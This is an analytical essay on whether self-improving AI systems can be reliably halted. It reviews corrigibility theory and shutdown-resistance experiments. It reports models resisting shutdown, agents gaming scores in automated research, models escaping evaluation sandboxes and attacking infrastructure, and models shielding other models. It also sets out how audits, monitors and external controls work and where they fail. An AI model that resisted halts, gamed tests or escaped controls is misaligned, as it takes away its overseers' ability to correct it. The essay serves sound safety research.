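Gillen uses human psychology to illustrate flaws that might appear in an AI only after it had run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person can follow good habits for years, then examine them and decide to drop them. Someone might have an ambition that never comes to mind until it is within reach. Or they might try to please an imagined mentor, and learn that mentor's blind spots.

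Patching can hide such flaws. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the model against examples of it, but when the behaviour disappears, developers don't know whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. Even a cooperative AI would have trouble warning them, because it would also have to guess how it would behave in situations it has not yet met.

Gillen concludes that this route to AGI is almost guaranteed to fail. His confidence comes largely from his own attempts to list flaws that could survive every test, and he admits that searching for flaws can make the risk look larger than it is. His point about patching is harder to dismiss, because each fix removes some of the evidence developers would need to find the remaining flaws.

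One commenter asks why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it begins and report it. Gillen accepts that this could happen but expects most such changes of mind to be sudden. The commenter replies that people often lose their religion in stages, with growing doubts along the way. Gillen agrees the analogy is decent. He compares the developers to a pastor trying to notice the doubts and redirect the believer, and says that sometimes works.

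A different reply is that a nearly aligned AI would do more and more of the work itself. If it knows that its job is to serve people whose wishes it doesn't fully understand, it will ask questions, learn from corrections and study human preferences. Gillen objects that it would stop being correctable once it had learned enough. The commenter answers that an agent that reasons well can always change its mind, because enough surprising evidence would make it look for an explanation it had missed.

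But this commenter accepts that the AI would eventually stop deferring to people and instead treat what they say as evidence. That would make a halt unreliable, because the AI might decide that the people ordering it to stop are mistaken.

The same commenter describes how engineers handle conditions they can't fully test. They can put a ship's joints in warm seawater, so that ten years of rust form in about a month, and then measure their strength. They can also take the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day, bring it back and spend a long time studying the readings. Gillen thinks AI researchers lack the theory to extrapolate from safe tests to dangerous conditions in this way. The short voyage is a good model for cautious self-improvement, but it depends on being able to bring the ship back and keep it in harbour.

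Gillen sees one way that working with AI to improve AI could turn out well. At some point, the engineers or their AI agents would realise that they can't find and fix problems well enough, and would push for a pause in AGI development and for research on systems whose beliefs and desires people can read.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) relies less on the model's cooperation. The plan is for early AGI that is about as capable as human experts. It assumes that developers won't know in advance whether an attempt to align a model will succeed, so it concentrates on catching the attempts that fail.

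Developers audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, the training that follows text prediction. They use many methods at once, including interpretability tools and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, which might be badly labelled data or a faulty reward. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change the procedure and try again. Once the audits find no warning signs, they release the model but continue to monitor it. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

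Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was exploiting the scoring of coding tasks, and the company partly fixed this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

No single audit is reliable enough, but Anthropic thinks half a dozen good and largely independent ones should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment at this level of capability. Repeated attempts make the audits less reliable, because developers keep trying until a model passes. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model with a 2% chance of passing all the audits. The chance that at least one has passed is about 10% after five attempts and 64% after fifty. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent, varied audits could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three audits could fail within a few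 attempts.

Every stage of the plan relies on developers being able to stop the system from changing. They audit a model that changes only when they retrain it, so a fault stays the same while they take time to find its cause. Rewinding the model restores only its weights, so developers would also have to stop an agent from rewriting its memory and tools or training a successor.

Anthropic acknowledges that alignment might be slow and expensive, and the plan would then need competition and regulation to leave developers enough time. It also expects the approach to start failing once models become much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. It hopes earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

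### Could automated research shorten the delay?

If AI systems could find and repair faults as fast as self-improvement creates them, developers would have less need for long halts. In one test of this, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study weak supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The teacher had about 0.5 billion weights and the student about 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better.

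The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher scored 60% and training on correct answers brought the student to 80%, a student that scored 75% would have recovered 0.75 of the gap. The two human researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four existing methods for seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

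Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared their findings on a forum. Without the different suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), warns that the problem was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

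The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily be noise.

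The two accounts differ on which idea was tested. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that the problem was their simple way of extracting the larger model's judgements. One trial of one idea doesn't show that automated research fails on large models, but this work doesn't include a success at that scale.

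The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Even without cheating, agents could submit unlimited answers, so the 0.97 may partly reflect methods fitted to this particular test.

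For these reasons, Anthropic wants people to inspect both the results and the methods, and expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them. The time people spend checking limits how much automation can shorten the delay. If correcting a fault takes ten days and people spend two of them checking the repair, correction would still take two days even if AI did everything else instantly.

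The same AI systems can also speed up self-improvement. In this example, if a round shrinks from a day to an hour while the delay falls from ten days to two, the delay rises from 10 rounds to 48. In the simple model of delay, correction would then fail if misalignment grew by slightly more than 2% per round, whereas before it could still work with growth of almost 10%.

Correction is more likely to work when rounds of self-modification are slow. If a successor takes three months to train, a two-day correction can easily keep pace. But an agent can rewrite its memory or instructions many times in two days, so people who want to check each repair will have to stop these rewrites while they work.

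## Can a halt be made reliable against the system it is meant to stop?

Preserving a system's goals, checking its changes and correcting it as it goes all require a halt at some point. But if a capable system stops only because it is willing to, developers must have partly aligned it before they can rely on a halt to help align it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues come close to this circularity objection in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they warn that sufficiently capable systems, especially ones that have heavily modified themselves, may be very difficult to correct "without their cooperation".

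Developers could escape the circle if a system's willingness to stop were much easier to produce than full alignment, because they could secure it early and rely on it while they finished aligning the system. They could also use external means, such as control of the computers, that work regardless of what the system prefers. Willingness to stop has to survive every round of self-modification, and external controls have to withstand a system that may become more capable each time.

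### Why a system might resist

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it will fail at its task if they do.

A system usually loses less from a halt than from a shutdown. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal as it is now and 15 if it keeps improving. It would lose 15 units if it were shut down but only 5 if it were halted, so it has less reason to resist the halt. But if it expects improvement to take it from 10 units to 1,000, it would lose almost as much from a halt as from a shutdown.

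The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better by running, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do better by stopping. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat foul things off the ground but drops them when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop because it cares about people's wishes or takes the request as a sign of danger.

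This is a good reason to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but it doesn't remove the circularity, since the agent must already care about people's wishes or trust their warnings. It does suggest that the agent may need only modest alignment, because it might get many things wrong and still stop when someone tells it to.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. For every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards gives a set that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of ways to carry on increases. Thorstad replies that models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely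 to steal an albino one. This reply is fair for a fixed model, but a self-modifying system can also lose what it learned, as the Absolute Zero models lost some of their refusals.

### Balancing the rewards for stopping

Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent with no incentive to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
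- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new agents.

"Corrigibility" examines a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function, *U*ₙ, for its normal work and another, *U*ₛ, that rewards shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

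Stuart Armstrong's method of *utility indifference* adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the two cases are always worth the same:

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed]

In the example, the correction raises the value of shutdown from 4 to 10. If a windfall makes the agent's normal work worth 50, the correction raises the value of shutdown to 50 too. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

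However, the agent now behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. If it were writing software to control construction machinery, it would not take an extra minute to make the machines obey the button. It would skip this step however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the correction makes up for any loss in that case. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up any utility, however small the amount, to make its successors obey shutdown commands. The same holds when it rewrites its own code. It has no incentive to prevent a shutdown, but it would delete its shutdown routine to save a millisecond.

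The method also gives the agent an incentive to gamble. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so normal work appears to be worth 10, and the correction makes shutdown worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it values doing so at 10 rather than 5.

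Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for removing its button or building successors without one, because the agent would still have a reason to look for routes that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that the AI wants to keep even when it can modify itself, that is, a reflectively stable switch. None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015 achieved this.

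### Interruptions that leave no lesson

Agents can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors because its trips outside often end without a reward.

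In their numerical example, an agent can earn 1 point per step by going through a place where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. Each step into the future halves the value of a point. Without interruptions, the two options are worth 2 and 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time, the value of the first option falls below 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will stay where nobody can interrupt it.

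An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong have the interruption temporarily override the agent's choice of action, rather than treat it as another event in the agent's surroundings. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning is already safely interruptible because it estimates an action's value from the best move available afterwards, so an override doesn't distort its estimates. Sarsa uses the move that actually follows, which may be the override. It becomes safely interruptible if its updates instead use the move the agent would have chosen.

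The proof holds only if the button sometimes fails to interrupt the agent, because the agent has to explore every option often enough to learn. The failures become rarer with time, but under one schedule that the proof allows, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A developer who used a button that always works would lose the guarantee about what the agent learns.

An agent that can edit all its own code can remove the override, because the override is part of the agent. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to maintain the override or build it into a successor. The guarantee also depends on the learning method, which a system might replace. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, the broad family that includes GRPO, can easily have the property. They also leave open how to handle scheduled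 interruptions, such as one every night at 2am, for which the agent should prepare its work. Regular pauses for testing would be interruptions of this kind.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to being stopped may still neglect its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent has a positive reason to preserve it. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

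Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the value will allow the action only when it is worth +10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, its gain from waiting is

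Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the value of the action and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows it.

Once the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who is wrong 5% of the time |
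|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these numbers, a robot that is more than about 97% confident does better by bypassing a person who makes one mistake in twenty. Sometimes a robot should do this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the person communicates preferences to the robot. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep the switch only if it is uncertain.

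The game applies to halts as well as shutdowns, since the proposed action could be a self-modification. But a self-improving system will usually learn more about what people want, and its reason to wait will shrink as it becomes more confident. It will also pass on what it has learned, so a successor may start out nearly certain. Developers could make the system less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the system can learn what the person wants only from that person's decision. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

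An agent's uncertainty must also be about its goal to give it a reason to accept correction. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it would be uncertain about which drugs to use but not about its goal.

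### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proposes giving them incomplete preferences, so that an agent has preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between a holiday in Norway and one in Peru would choose Norway if it came with a free sandwich, but someone who can't rank the two wouldn't let a sandwich decide it. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to its running time might resist shutdown for a tiny benefit, but an agent that can't rank different running times has no reason to do so.

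Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds, where they collected coins. The training rewards an agent for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whichever it chooses. The randomness score is

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses a game of length *l*. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

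Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100, but a neutral agent averages 50.5. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept his money. The dodger ignores that his choice affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores its power to lengthen the game. The loss of usefulness is real when a longer run would do more good, although some loss is hard to avoid in any agent that won't act to prolong its own operation.

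The proposal has a more basic gap when applied to self-modification. A halt leaves the system running, so a future with a halt can last as long as one without it. The agent may therefore prefer the future in which it keeps improving, and resist the halt for the usual reasons. A designer could try measuring length in rounds of self-modification instead of running time, so that the agent has no preference about when the rounds end. The designer would then have to decide whether a successor's rounds count.

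The disposition may also not last. The agent has no preference between self-modifications that lead to different running times, so it may have no reason to avoid one that gives it a preference about how long it runs.

### Giving the system an easy way to stop

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores the opposite approach, making shutdown the system's main goal. The system starts inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with a simple, reliable off switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but the inner one only strong enough that they would start to worry if the system escaped it.

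One proposal is to give a system the primary goal of switching itself off and the secondary goal of doing useful work, which it pursues when it can't reach the switch. A system capable enough to be dangerous should get out of the inner sandbox and switch itself off. Developers might also set up a public web page that triggers a shutdown after a single visit, so that the system could stop at once if it gained unrestricted internet access. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes a similar proposal and includes unexpected recursive self-improvement among the abilities that developers may want to prevent.

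The best-known objection is that a shutdown-seeking system might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is a serious problem. An easily accessible shutdown switch should reduce the risk, but a system still in the inner sandbox can't reach the switch and might try to influence people instead.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the plan to prevent dangerous AI:

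1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the switch.
2. Developers build and test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That system uses the switch immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Commercial pressure threatens the last one, because a company whose system keeps switching itself off might just strengthen the inner sandbox. Self-modification threatens the second, since a system that chooses its own changes could pass from harmless to dangerous in one round. It might even have a reason to try, because becoming more capable is a way to reach a switch it can't reach now.

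The plan also does little about successors. A system that wants only its own shutdown has no obvious reason to give a successor the same goal. Conitzer worries that such a system might create other powerful AI systems just to make sure it stays off. Like any shutdown, this one wouldn't stop a successor already training elsewhere.

### What happens when people tell models to stop

Tests of language models give some evidence of how far a halt can rely on a system's willingness to stop. In 2025 Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority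 over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
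| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown had priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same instructions, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. The model had been told to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. But the researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions were less effective.

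In the discussion below the post, a critic argues that with clear instructions, the model can still infer that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and that for now it gives more weight to the instruction. The critic adds that developers can't write an instruction for every situation in which such reasoning might lead to harm. One of the researchers replies that the model only needs to infer that this shutdown would interrupt this task, so the experiment is no longer evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

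For a halt, a model's behaviour matters more than its motive. Every model complied once it had finished its task, but a system told to keep improving itself never finishes. Developers would therefore have to halt it mid-task, which is when the resistance occurred. Encouragingly, clear priorities nearly eliminated the resistance, though 1,000 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

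A much larger test followed in October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted six kinds of shutdown request into recordings of agents doing software work and asked seven models to respond, running 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature showing that the request came from a trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work.

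In separate, smaller runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the agents read, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, were:

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
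| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is giving the order. Authentication helps prevent saboteurs from halting a model and helps the model trust genuine requests, but it doesn't ensure compliance. In the recordings of real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter gave the task's importance as the reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations don't establish a model's underlying motive.

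Even the best results fall short of a reliable halt. If a model ignored 0.3% of orders at random, an operator who gave it one order a day would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one ignored within a year. The tests also measure only how a model responds to an order it has received, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. And the researchers gave every model its goal, so the tests can't show how a model with misaligned goals of its own would respond.

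Another problem is that a model assigned to halt another may protect it instead. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that this could come from patterns in human writing or from a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, a developer shouldn't assume that an older model will halt its successor just because it would accept a halt itself.

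### Stopping a system from outside

External controls avoid the circularity, at least at first, because they restrict what a system can do and leave its preferences unchanged. Each control covers only some of the ways a system can change.

| Means | What it can stop | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Control of computing power | Training runs, including a successor's | Edits to prompts, memory and tools, which need very little computing; machines the developers don't control |
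| Control of write access to the weights | Changes to the protected model | Changes to other layers; a successor trained elsewhere |
| Control of write access to prompts, memory, tools and code | Lasting changes to those layers | Changes that the system persuades a person to make |
| Willingness to accept a halt | In principle, changes on any layer or machine | Changes that remove the willingness; successors that never had it |

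A system's willingness to stop can protect layers that developers forgot to lock. External controls don't depend on training, so they can keep working after a round of self-modification has damaged that willingness. But they don't automatically carry over to a successor, so developers have to put them around every new system, including any they didn't know the old one was building. Developers also have to keep the controls beyond the system's reach.

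People are another weak point. Conitzer considers running an AI in complete isolation, switching it off, and only then reading its work. Even then, the people reading it might be tricked into restarting the AI outside its sandbox.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, since a system smarter than people may find a way around limits that seemed secure. This is a strong argument against trusting external controls indefinitely, but a weaker one against using them on systems that can't yet defeat them. Developers don't need those systems' cooperation, so the circularity objection doesn't apply.

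The timing of a halt therefore matters. If developers halt a system while they can still contain it, it can't modify itself further to become harder to contain, and they have time to work on its willingness to accept the next halt. If they wait, each round of self-modification may bring the system closer to the point where only its own willingness would stop it. They may not know where that point is, and a system that has passed it could have a reason to hide that.

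Using both external controls and a system's own compliance with halts is better than relying on either alone, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a system refuses one halt in 100 and external controls fail one time in 100, independent failures would coincide only once in 10,000. The failures probably aren't independent, because the same round of self-modification could make a system less likely to stop when told and more able to get past the controls.

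## What means of halting exist in 2026?

Inside an AI company, the system that improves itself includes people as well as software. Researchers choose what to try, agents write code and run experiments, and training runs turn the results into a new model. No single switch stops all of this, so a halt requires managers to cancel the runs, engineers to cut off the agents' access, and researchers to work on something else.

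AI companies took some of these steps in 2026, usually to improve security or slow progress. Those steps help with alignment only if they keep the system unchanged long enough for people to test and correct it.

### Waiting periods

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that during Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company can't use a new frontier model to improve later ones but may still use it for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

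The wait gives testers two weeks with a model before it can influence its successor. But the wait ends on a fixed date, even if engineers are still repairing a fault. Anthropic could extend it but has not promised to. During the wait, people and older models can keep building the successor.

The exemption for safety work makes sense but is hard to police. If the new model writes faster training code for a safety experiment, the same code could speed up the training of a more capable model.

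The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would leave time for slower tests, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. His proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect would depend largely on what counts as significant. If a model had to score 10% higher than its predecessor to trigger the wait, ten updates of 3% each would raise the score by 34% without triggering it. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

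Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much such waits would slow progress. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
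| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland considers the 60 to 90 days helpful but too short.

These figures measure pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive. The time to test each model matters more for alignment. A 60-day wait gives testers 60 days with every generation it covers, even if it delays fully automated research by only two months overall.

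### Delayed and suspended training runs

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January at the earliest. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement.

The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Moving staff slows self-improvement in a way a technical control can't, because the people who would have designed the next round are working on something else.

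Lifland's model suggests that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues, and a run that starts later can use better methods.

Unlike the 14-day wait, the postponement depends on progress. But Anthropic itself judges that progress, under heavy competitive pressure. Amodei points out that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot to give up. The postponement also applies only to the successor, so the company's existing models can keep changing and doing research.

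Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop self-improvement, because the company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

OpenAI came closer to a halt in the summer of 2026, after its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

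OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one at a time before letting them resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

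During the two-week pause, OpenAI mainly secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. This work was necessary, but it did not change the models themselves. The hold on the largest run fits the argument for a halt better, because OpenAI intended to use the time to run smaller experiments and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It is the clearest case in 2026 of a company delaying further training to wait for test results, but it covered only one run, and smaller-scale training continued.

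### Promises to stop at a threshold

A company can also decide in advance when it will stop. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as either an agent that does research better than the best human scientists or a sustained increase in the speed of development. To meet the second criterion, OpenAI would have to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks each, for several months. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI has pledged to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

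*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both signs would come too late and that neither is measurable. With the second sign, for example, if a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means three, OpenAI could build about three more generations after the one that needed testing before the threshold required it to stop.

The critic would instead have OpenAI halt when an independent body measures a model's *time horizon* at two months. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This trigger is clearer, but someone would have to build much longer tests before a model reaches it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time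 work is about 350 hours. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, as Anthropic said they were, a model would reach that level about 18 months after Mythos Preview.

The pledge also has a weak end condition, because a company could specify safeguards without changing the model. The framework's separate rule about safeguards during development is stricter, because it requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently.

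OpenAI has already had to apply the framework to another danger, cyberattacks. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* suggested that the company might have passed the point where it had promised to stop. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

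OpenAI paused a lot of work during those weeks, but not all development. Its experience shows how a threshold can fail to stop a system from changing even when the developer takes the threshold seriously. The company needs evidence to decide whether a model has crossed it, and the model or its successors may change while the company gathers that evidence.

One way to halt training is to make stopping the default. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a thorough, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Uncertainty about the risk would then keep a run halted longer instead of delaying the halt. But OpenAI describes full safety cases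 as an aspiration and says its guidelines are early.

Lifland doubts that capability thresholds tied to safety improvements are the best way to slow AI, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and Lifland thinks contested judgements about risk are hard to avoid because the science of assessing it is immature. A computing limit would lengthen every round of self-improvement, giving testers more time, but it wouldn't stop the next round if they found a fault.

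Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal training as well as commercial releases if either posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would help when a company knows it should stop but fears falling behind. Lifland supports the power despite expecting disputes over how to use it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

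### Alarms and the stop itself

Most of these measures stop work that people have scheduled. A system that goes wrong between scheduled tests has to trigger an alarm before anyone can halt it. OpenAI has described its alarm in the most detail. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.

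OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. If the alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff get another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is sensible because staff can stop the activity without first proving that something is wrong. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

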